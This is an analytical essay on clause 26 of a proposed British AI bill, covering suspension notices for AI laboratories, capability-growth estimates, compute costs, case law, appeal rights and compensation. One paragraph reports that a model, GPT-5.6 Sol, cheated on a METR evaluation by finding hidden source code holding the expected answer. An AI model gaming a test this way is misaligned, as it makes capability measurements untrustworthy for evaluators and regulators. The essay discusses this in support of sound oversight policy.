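METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The AI Security Institute later estimated a little over four months, using a stricter standard of 80% success. The effect of a halt follows from a short formula:

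task length after the halt = task length before × 2^(length of halt ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the best models can complete ten-hour tasks when a British laboratory receives a notice. The table shows what other developers' models could do when the notice ends.

| Length of halt | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours |
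| 90 days | 20 hours | 17 hours | 14 hours |
| Six months | 41 hours | 28 hours | 19 hours |
| One year | 172 hours | 80 hours | 36 hours |

The suspended model does not improve during the suspension. If it could do tasks twice as long as any competitor's model at the start, then at the fastest rate competitors would catch up in 89 days, and after six months their models could do tasks about twice as long as the suspended model could. At the slowest rate, the suspended model would still have a slight lead after six months. During a three-year halt, roughly as long as the American pause on gain-of-function research, the length of tasks that competitors' models can do would increase 48-fold even at the slowest rate.

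The Home Secretary's evidence therefore goes out of date quickly. A minister might correctly believe in January that a laboratory's hacking agent can do something no other system can. By April that might no longer be true, and the case for the notice would be weaker because others would have little left to learn from the laboratory.

The figures in the table are less certain than they look. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and most of them are above that. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. On one task, the model found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model appears able to do much longer tasks if such attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*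 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

AI may also improve at a different pace outside the tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He points out that from June to October, the tasks OpenAI's models could reliably complete in the company's own work lengthened much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every 110 days, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' spending on compute.

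METR's study of Anthropic gives another way to measure how much progress one company would lose in a halt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, six months of lost work equals about 11 months of progress at the earlier pace, or 9 to 17 months across the interval. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

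### The cost of an idle cluster

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates DeepSeek's training costs at a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. At that price, a cluster of 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour to rent, even if nobody uses it.

- 30 days: 20,000 × $2 × 720 hours = $28.8 million
- Six months: 20,000 × $2 × 4,380 hours ≈ $175 million
- One year: 20,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $350 million

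The H800 is an old chip, and a cluster of newer ones could easily cost twice as much. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts and power costs $80 per megawatt-hour, leaving the cluster idle for six months would save about $10 million in electricity. A company that owned its chips would pay no rent, but the chips would lose value while they sat unused.

These costs assume an order against the whole cluster. If the notice forbids only one training run, the company can use the chips for something else, and the direct loss may be small. Falling behind could do more harm. ChinaTalk's estimate put American AI only six or seven months ahead of Chinese AI, so a six-month halt of every American developer would use up most of that lead if Chinese progress did not slow as well. A six-month notice could also put a start-up with five months of cash out of business.

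### Repeated orders and lasting dangers

A short time limit does little good if a minister can keep renewing the order. British control orders for terrorism suspects lasted 12 months, but the Home Secretary could renew them any number of times, and a few people spent more than four years under one. The 2011 Act that replaced them allowed two years at most, unless the suspect engaged in new terrorism-related activity. In early 2014 the first measures under that Act reached the limit and ended, whether or not officials still considered the suspects dangerous. Parliament later raised the limit to five years.

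A similar rule already applies to British consumer goods. Trading standards officers can suspend the supply of a product for six months. They can serve a second notice on the same trader for the same goods only if a prosecution or forfeiture case is pending when the first ends. Clause 26 has no such rule, and clause 29 would let the Home Secretary renew an emergency direction nine times in a row, with a statement to Parliament at each renewal.

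Opponents of a short limit can reply that the danger may last much longer than the notice. A stored model keeps its abilities, so an agent that can break into 28 of 50 practice networks in January can do the same in July. The researchers who trained it will also remember how they did it. A fixed end date could encourage the company to wait without changing anything, particularly if the notice stopped only one project and the staff on that project had other work.

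However, the danger can shrink while the weights stay the same. Defenders may repair the flaws that the agent exploits, or other developers may release models just as good at hacking. A notice also contains knowledge less effectively as researchers leave for other jobs. A time limit would make the Home Secretary check whether any of this had happened, and he or she could still renew the notice if the danger remained.

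A series of temporary notices is a poor way to deal with a permanent danger. The government could ask both Houses to add a dangerous research aim to the list of accelerants, which would ban it for everyone. If it had evidence that the company had developed or helped to develop ASI illegally, it could prosecute, and a conviction would let the court order the destruction of the weights. Both routes are harder than renewing a notice, but a three-year suspension is close to a permanent ban, and a company in that position should get a decision from Parliament or a court.

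The American bill addresses the same problem with permanent bans. According to Reason, it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed precursor traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do that. If so, those models would remain banned after the temporary pause ends, because the ban on precursor traits has no end date. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times.

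### The evidence that should end a suspension

What a company should have to show depends on why the Home Secretary acted.

| Reason for the notice | Evidence that should end it | Who should produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The company hid a cluster of chips | A full return that matches its electricity and purchase records | The company, with a check by inspectors |
| Engineers rewarded a model for breaking into networks | Training records without those rewards, and a new test of the model | The company for the records, the AI Security Institute for the test |
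| AI systems ran research on their own | Logs of a person approving each stage beforehand | The company |
| The laboratory had a dangerous method that nobody else knew | Proof that others already use it or have published it | Either side |
| The Home Secretary relied on a false report | A reassessment of the remaining evidence | The Home Secretary |

The company should not have to prove that its work carries no risk, because nobody could prove that about any AI research. A clinical hold avoids this problem by giving the sponsor a list of deficiencies to correct. A suspension notice could do the same, since it must already specify its grounds. To stop the list from growing with each answer, the Home Secretary could be limited to adding points that arise from the company's answer or from new evidence.

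Some evidence would justify lifting only part of a notice. For example, if engineers removed the rewards for hacking, the laboratory could resume training from a checkpoint saved before it introduced those rewards. The newer weights would still have the hacking skill, so the ban on using them should stay.

Companies have most of the records, but the government has the intelligence about threats and controls the official tests. It therefore makes sense for the company to produce evidence of what it has changed, and for the Home Secretary to show with current evidence that the remaining danger justifies keeping the notice. Otherwise the company could have to disprove an assessment it cannot read.

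The Home Secretary would also need a deadline for answering. The FDA's 30-day deadline would cost the owner of the idle cluster almost $29 million at DeepSeek's rental price. A 14-day deadline would cut that by about half but might leave too little time for a proper test. If the FDA misses its deadline, a clinical hold continues, which protects patients but leaves the sponsor waiting. For AI, a Home Secretary who missed the deadline could be required to sign a single short extension with reasons, after which the notice would lapse.

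Parliament could combine these rules by limiting a first notice to 30 days. During that time inspectors would examine the laboratory and the company would answer the listed points. A fuller decision could then extend the notice to six months, with renewals on the same terms as clause 29. After two years in total, any renewal would need a vote in both Houses.

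## Hearing, appeal and compensation

Even a 30-day halt can cost a laboratory tens of millions of dollars. Clause 26 gives the laboratory no right to respond before the notice takes effect, no appeal afterwards and no compensation if the notice was a mistake. It also does not require the Home Secretary to keep the notice proportionate to the danger, although ControlAI's draft requires this for emergency directions, safety precautions and civil penalties. General law would fill some of these gaps, because courts expect ministers to act fairly and the Human Rights Act protects companies' property.

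### The order against Bank Mellat

The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) concerned an order much like a suspension notice. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury told every financial firm in the UK to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The order took effect three days later. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, the Treasury had to "reasonably believe" that the weapons work posed a significant risk to British interests.

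That Act had several safeguards that clause 26 lacks. An order lapsed after 28 days unless Parliament approved it, and after a year in any case. It had to be proportionate to the risk, and anyone affected could ask the High Court to set it aside.

The order shut the bank out of London. In the year to March 2009 it had issued about $11 billion in letters of credit, which guarantee payment to exporters, and roughly a quarter of that business went through the UK. The bank estimated its lost revenue at about $25 million a year. It also could not withdraw €183 million it had deposited with its part-owned London subsidiary.

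The UK Supreme Court quashed the order on two grounds. By six votes to three, it held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order. This duty comes from the common law, so it applies even if the statute does not mention it. The only exceptions are when Parliament has excluded the duty, or when a hearing would be impractical or defeat the purpose of the order. The bank's right to challenge the order in court afterwards was not enough, because the order harmed the bank immediately. The dissenting judges thought that Parliament had laid down a complete procedure and that courts should not add to it.

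The court also held, by five votes to four, that the order was disproportionate. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court* (2013), the bank had unknowingly served two entities involved in the weapons programmes, despite careful checks. Any comparable bank ran the same risk, so the majority found it arbitrary to single out this one. The Treasury had also given Parliament a different justification from the one it gave the judges. Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading judgment, nevertheless accepted that nuclear proliferation justified a precautionary approach and that ministers were best placed to judge the danger.

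The ruling in *Bank Mellat* would help a laboratory that was suspended for filing a compute return late while a competitor with a perfect filing record continued identical research. The Home Secretary could reply that clause 26 did not permit a notice to the competitor. But suspending one laboratory does little to reduce the danger if the other continues the same research, and an emergency direction might have covered both. The outcome is hard to predict because *Bank Mellat* was decided by a narrow majority.

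The laboratory would also have a good claim to a hearing before the notice is issued. Clause 26 does not exclude one, although the Home Secretary could argue from the plans for "expedited issue" in clause 34 that some notices cannot wait. The bank could not have done much harm with a few days' warning, whereas a laboratory could copy its model's weights to another country in about an hour. A preservation notice would not prevent this, because it forbids only deleting or altering data. The case for skipping the hearing would be much weaker if the run was not due to start for a month and the laboratory had always cooperated.

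A laboratory that was wrongly denied a hearing might still not get the notice quashed, because since 2015 courts in England and Wales have normally had to refuse a remedy if the minister would very probably have made the same decision anyway.

### The sanctions on Eugene Shvidler

In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court upheld two sanctions measures that the government had imposed over Russia's war in Ukraine. The government had frozen the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a businessman with ties to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich, and detained a yacht owned by the company Dalston Projects.

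All five judges applied the proportionality test from *Bank Mellat*, according to Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations*. The majority assessed proportionality for itself but gave ministers a wide margin in deciding how to restrain Russia, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025) explains. The government's power to license exceptions softened the freeze somewhat.

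Datar's *Proportionality and judicial deference* points out that Lord Leggatt agreed with the majority about the yacht but not about Shvidler. He thought the government had not shown how freezing Shvidler's assets would advance the aims of the sanctions. He also objected to making it a crime for someone who had done nothing unlawful to deal with his own property. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Ruling Affirms Government’s Sanctions Regime* reports that he called the measure "Orwellian" and warned against "guilt by association". Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) calls the case his "*Liversidge v Anderson* moment", a reference to Lord Atkin's wartime dissent.

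A Home Secretary defending a suspension notice would rely on *Shvidler*, and could add that the laboratory, unlike Shvidler, had broken a rule. But sanctions put pressure on a government by restricting many people, so a small contribution to that pressure can justify each freeze. A suspension notice has to reduce a particular danger by stopping a particular activity, so a judge can more easily ask whether it works. Clause 26 also has no licensing scheme for exceptions.

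### Four steps applied to one training run

Suppose a laboratory is training a coding agent on 6,000 sets of practice tasks, 300 of which reward it for breaking into networks. Those rewards contravene the regulations on precautions. The Home Secretary stops the whole run for six months, and the laboratory claims that this is a disproportionate interference with its possessions. The court would take four steps:

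1. **Is the aim important enough to limit a basic right?** Preventing a system that could defeat the police or the army clearly is.
2. **Is the notice rationally connected to that aim?** It is if the agent was gaining an ability that others lack. The connection is much weaker if anyone can already download a model that hacks just as well.
3. **Could a milder measure have worked?** Removing the 300 sets of hacking tasks would leave 95% of the practice tasks in place. The Home Secretary would need evidence that this was not enough, for example because the agent was also learning to hack from ordinary programming tasks.
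4. **Does the notice strike a fair balance?** The court would weigh the remaining danger against the cost to the laboratory. Six months is harder to justify if inspectors could finish their tests in three weeks.

The laboratory's strongest argument would probably be on the third step. A notice limited to the hacking tasks, or a 30-day halt of the whole run while inspectors tested the agent, would be much easier to defend than the six-month halt.

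The Human Rights Act is not a full substitute for an express duty in clause 26 to consider milder measures. In *Belfast City Council v Miss Behavin'* (2007), a case about a sex shop's licence, the House of Lords held that a court must decide whether the result violates a right, rather than whether the authority reasoned properly about rights. A Home Secretary who never considered a milder measure could therefore still win if the judge thought the notice proportionate. If clause 26 contained the duty, failing to consider milder measures would itself be a legal error under clause 29. The duty would also make officials look for a narrower order before they stop the work, when a narrower order can still save the laboratory money.

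### Evidence that emerges after the halt

Under the present draft, a laboratory would challenge a notice in court mainly through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the minister acted lawfully. The laboratory would need the court's permission to bring the case, and the notice would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. In a full appeal, by contrast, a court or tribunal can decide for itself whether the facts justified the notice.

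The difference decided *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (UK Supreme Court, 2018). In April 2013 inspectors visited an offshore installation and concluded that the stairways to its helicopter deck were so badly corroded that someone could fall through. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. They served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, removed the metalwork in July and had it tested. The expert report, dated March 2014, found that all of it met the British Standard for strength except the panel the inspector had hit, which was too damaged to assess.

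The inspector argued that the tribunal should ignore the report because he could not have known the results when he served the notice. In 2015 the Court of Appeal in England had accepted this argument in another case, reasoning that an inspector can be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. The Scottish court disagreed, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Scottish court. Lady Black explained that the appeal was against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal had to decide whether the stairs were dangerous in April 2013, and it could use any relevant evidence.

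Lady Black did not think this would discourage inspectors. They often have to act urgently on incomplete information, and an inspector might feel "less inhibited" about serving a notice if an appeal could correct a mistake. Chevron still had to obey the notice in the meantime, and breaking it would have been a crime even though the tribunal later cancelled it.

The same situation is likely to arise with AI, because officials may have to stop a model before they can test it properly. Suppose a quick inspection finds that an agent can break into 28 of 50 practice networks, and the Home Secretary stops its training. Two months later, researchers discover that the networks' builders left passwords in 20 of the 28, so the agent broke into only eight without that help. A court on judicial review could still find the notice lawful, because the Home Secretary reasonably relied on the first test.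 But a tribunal hearing an appeal like Chevron's could consider the new evidence and cancel the notice.

A saved model is better evidence than Chevron's stairs in one respect, because its weights stay the same, while metal can keep corroding between the inspection and the test. A test in July can therefore measure exactly the model that the Home Secretary stopped in May. Better testing methods could also help the government by revealing a skill that the first inspectors missed.

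Testing the saved model would not settle everything, however, because clause 26 concerns the risk from continuing the work, and a checkpoint cannot show what the agent would have learned in three more months. The tribunal would still have to predict this, perhaps by comparing earlier checkpoints to see how fast the skill was improving. This kind of appeal would also not help if the danger disappeared after the notice was issued, so the laboratory would then need a right to have the notice reviewed.

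### Secret tests and closed hearings

Inspectors can keep the design of a test secret from the laboratory, so it might never learn about the passwords left in the practice networks. It might also never see intelligence about a foreign state's interest in the model.

A court can hear sensitive evidence in a closed material procedure, which excludes the claimant and its lawyers. A security-cleared barrister called a special advocate represents the claimant's interests but normally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the claimant. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended these hearings to the main civil courts, according to New Law Journal's *Iran bank wins sanctions case*.

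*Bank Mellat* shows why judges should be wary of closed hearings. The Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in that case, after deciding by six votes to three that it had the power. The judges then found that the secret judgment they had closed the hearing to read could not have affected their reasoning. Lord Hope called the Treasury's approach "a misuse of the procedure".

Bank Mellat later won a ruling in a challenge to sanctions imposed in 2011 and 2012. The Court of Appeal held that the Treasury had to disclose enough for the bank to refute the essential allegations, as 11KBW's *Amy Rogers in Court of Appeal in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* reports. A laboratory could rely on this ruling, since the claimant was also a company. Besides the score of 28 out of 50, the laboratory would need to know roughly what kind of networks the testers used, which tools they gave the agent and how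 they counted a success.

Special advocates are lawyers, so they would probably not notice a stray password in a test network. They would need help from an independent engineer with security clearance who could examine the tasks and rerun some of them. If a test was confidential but did not affect national security, the court could instead show it to a few named outside experts and forbid them from disclosing it to the laboratory's staff. That would protect the test without excluding everyone on the laboratory's side.

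### Paying for mistaken notices

English law does not generally compensate people just because a minister acted unlawfully. The Human Rights Act allows damages for a breach of rights if a court considers them necessary, and Bank Mellat claimed on this basis. *Bank Mellat settles UK sanctions damages claim* (Lester, 2019) reported that the bank first sought $4 billion, 160 times its own estimate of its yearly revenue loss, and later reduced the claim to $1.6 billion plus interest.

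In 2016 the Court of Appeal ruled out the part of Bank Mellat's claim based on its London subsidiary's lost earnings, because the subsidiary could have sued for them itself (UK Human Rights Blog, *Bank Mellat's $4bn claim*, 2016). The court left open whether the bank could recover income from future business. That question would matter greatly to an AI developer, whose main loss might be the profits from a model it never finished.

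The two sides settled in June 2019, just before a five-week trial. Browning, in *U.K. Settles $1.6 Billion Damages Claim Brought by Iranian Bank*, reports the bank's lawyers as saying that the sum was undisclosed and that the government had spent £35 million on its defence. Lester gives the settlement as £1.25 billion, but this may be the amount the bank claimed rather than what it received, because it is so close to the reduced claim, which she converts to £1.27 billion.

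A statutory scheme could follow the Consumer Protection Act, which makes compensation depend on whether there was a breach. The results would differ from those under the Human Rights Act:

| What a court later finds | Human Rights Act | Consumer Protection Act rule |
|---|---|---|
| No breach, and a disproportionate notice | Damages possible | Payment, unless the company brought the notice on itself |
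| No breach, but a reasonable belief and a proportionate notice | Nothing | Payment, unless the company brought the notice on itself |
| A breach, but a harmless model | Damages only if the notice was disproportionate | Nothing |

The second row is the strongest case for a compensation scheme. If the Home Secretary makes a reasonable mistake, one innocent company bears the cost of a precaution that benefits everyone. The third row shows that the consumer rule would suit clause 26 poorly as drafted, because a laboratory that filed one late return would get nothing even if its model proved harmless.

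Opponents can argue that having to pay compensation would make ministers afraid to issue notices. Renting the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier costs about $175 million for six months. If there were a one-in-four chance that the notice was mistaken, the expected compensation would be about $44 million. That is small compared with the harm the legislation is meant to prevent, but ministers may still hesitate, because a payment to a technology company would make headlines and nobody would know if a halt had prevented a disaster.

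Some fear of having to pay for mistakes would be healthy, since it would give a minister a reason to order a narrower halt. Parliament could reduce the rest by paying compensation from central funds rather than the Home Office budget, and by covering only direct costs such as idle chips and wages. If the laboratory could use its chips for other work during the halt, the payment might be very small. Companies that had hidden relevant information should get nothing, which would give laboratories another reason to keep full records and show them to inspectors.

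The scheme would also have to define "mistake" carefully. If a run had a 4% chance of contributing to superintelligence, the Home Secretary could still have been right to stop it even if it later contributed nothing. Compensation should depend on whether the conditions for the notice were met when the minister gave it, judged on all the evidence now available. A tribunal hearing an appeal like Chevron's would already have to decide that.

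### Amending clause 26

These amendments would bring clause 26 roughly level with existing stop notices:

- **Appeal.** The recipient could appeal to a tribunal within 21 days, as Chevron could, on the facts, the law or proportionality. The tribunal could cancel or change the notice, consider evidence that emerged later and sit with technical experts. The 1974 Act already allows assessors in appeals against prohibition notices.
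- **Conditions for lifting the notice.** The notice would list what the recipient must put right, and the Home Secretary would have to withdraw it once the recipient had done so.
- **Compensation.** The government would pay the direct costs of a notice that failed the statutory conditions, unless the recipient had concealed information or otherwise brought the notice on itself.

Three further changes would go beyond most existing notices but suit the larger sums and secret evidence involved:

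- **Proportionality.** The Home Secretary would have to consider the factors in clause 29(6), along with the effect on customers who share the equipment.
- **Hearing.** The recipient would have seven days to respond to a draft notice. In an urgent case the Home Secretary could act at once and hear the recipient within the following seven days.
- **Disclosure.** The recipient would receive enough of the evidence to answer the essential allegations, and an independent engineer could examine any secret test.

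A laboratory with seven days' warning of a suspension notice could finish a short run or send the weights abroad before the notice took effect. This risk is a good reason for the exception for urgent cases, but it is not an argument against allowing an appeal, because the notice would stay in force until the tribunal decided.

A slow appeal would hurt the recipient of a suspension notice. Chevron's expert report came out 11 months after the inspection, and the Supreme Court ruled almost four years after that. A laboratory could run out of money long before then, so the tribunal should have a deadline, such as 28 days, for its first decision.

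The tribunal's power to suspend a notice during an appeal needs more care. If a training run had nine days left and the tribunal let it continue, the laboratory would finish the model before the tribunal had decided whether to allow it. The tribunal could instead allow only the parts of the work that the Home Secretary did not consider dangerous.
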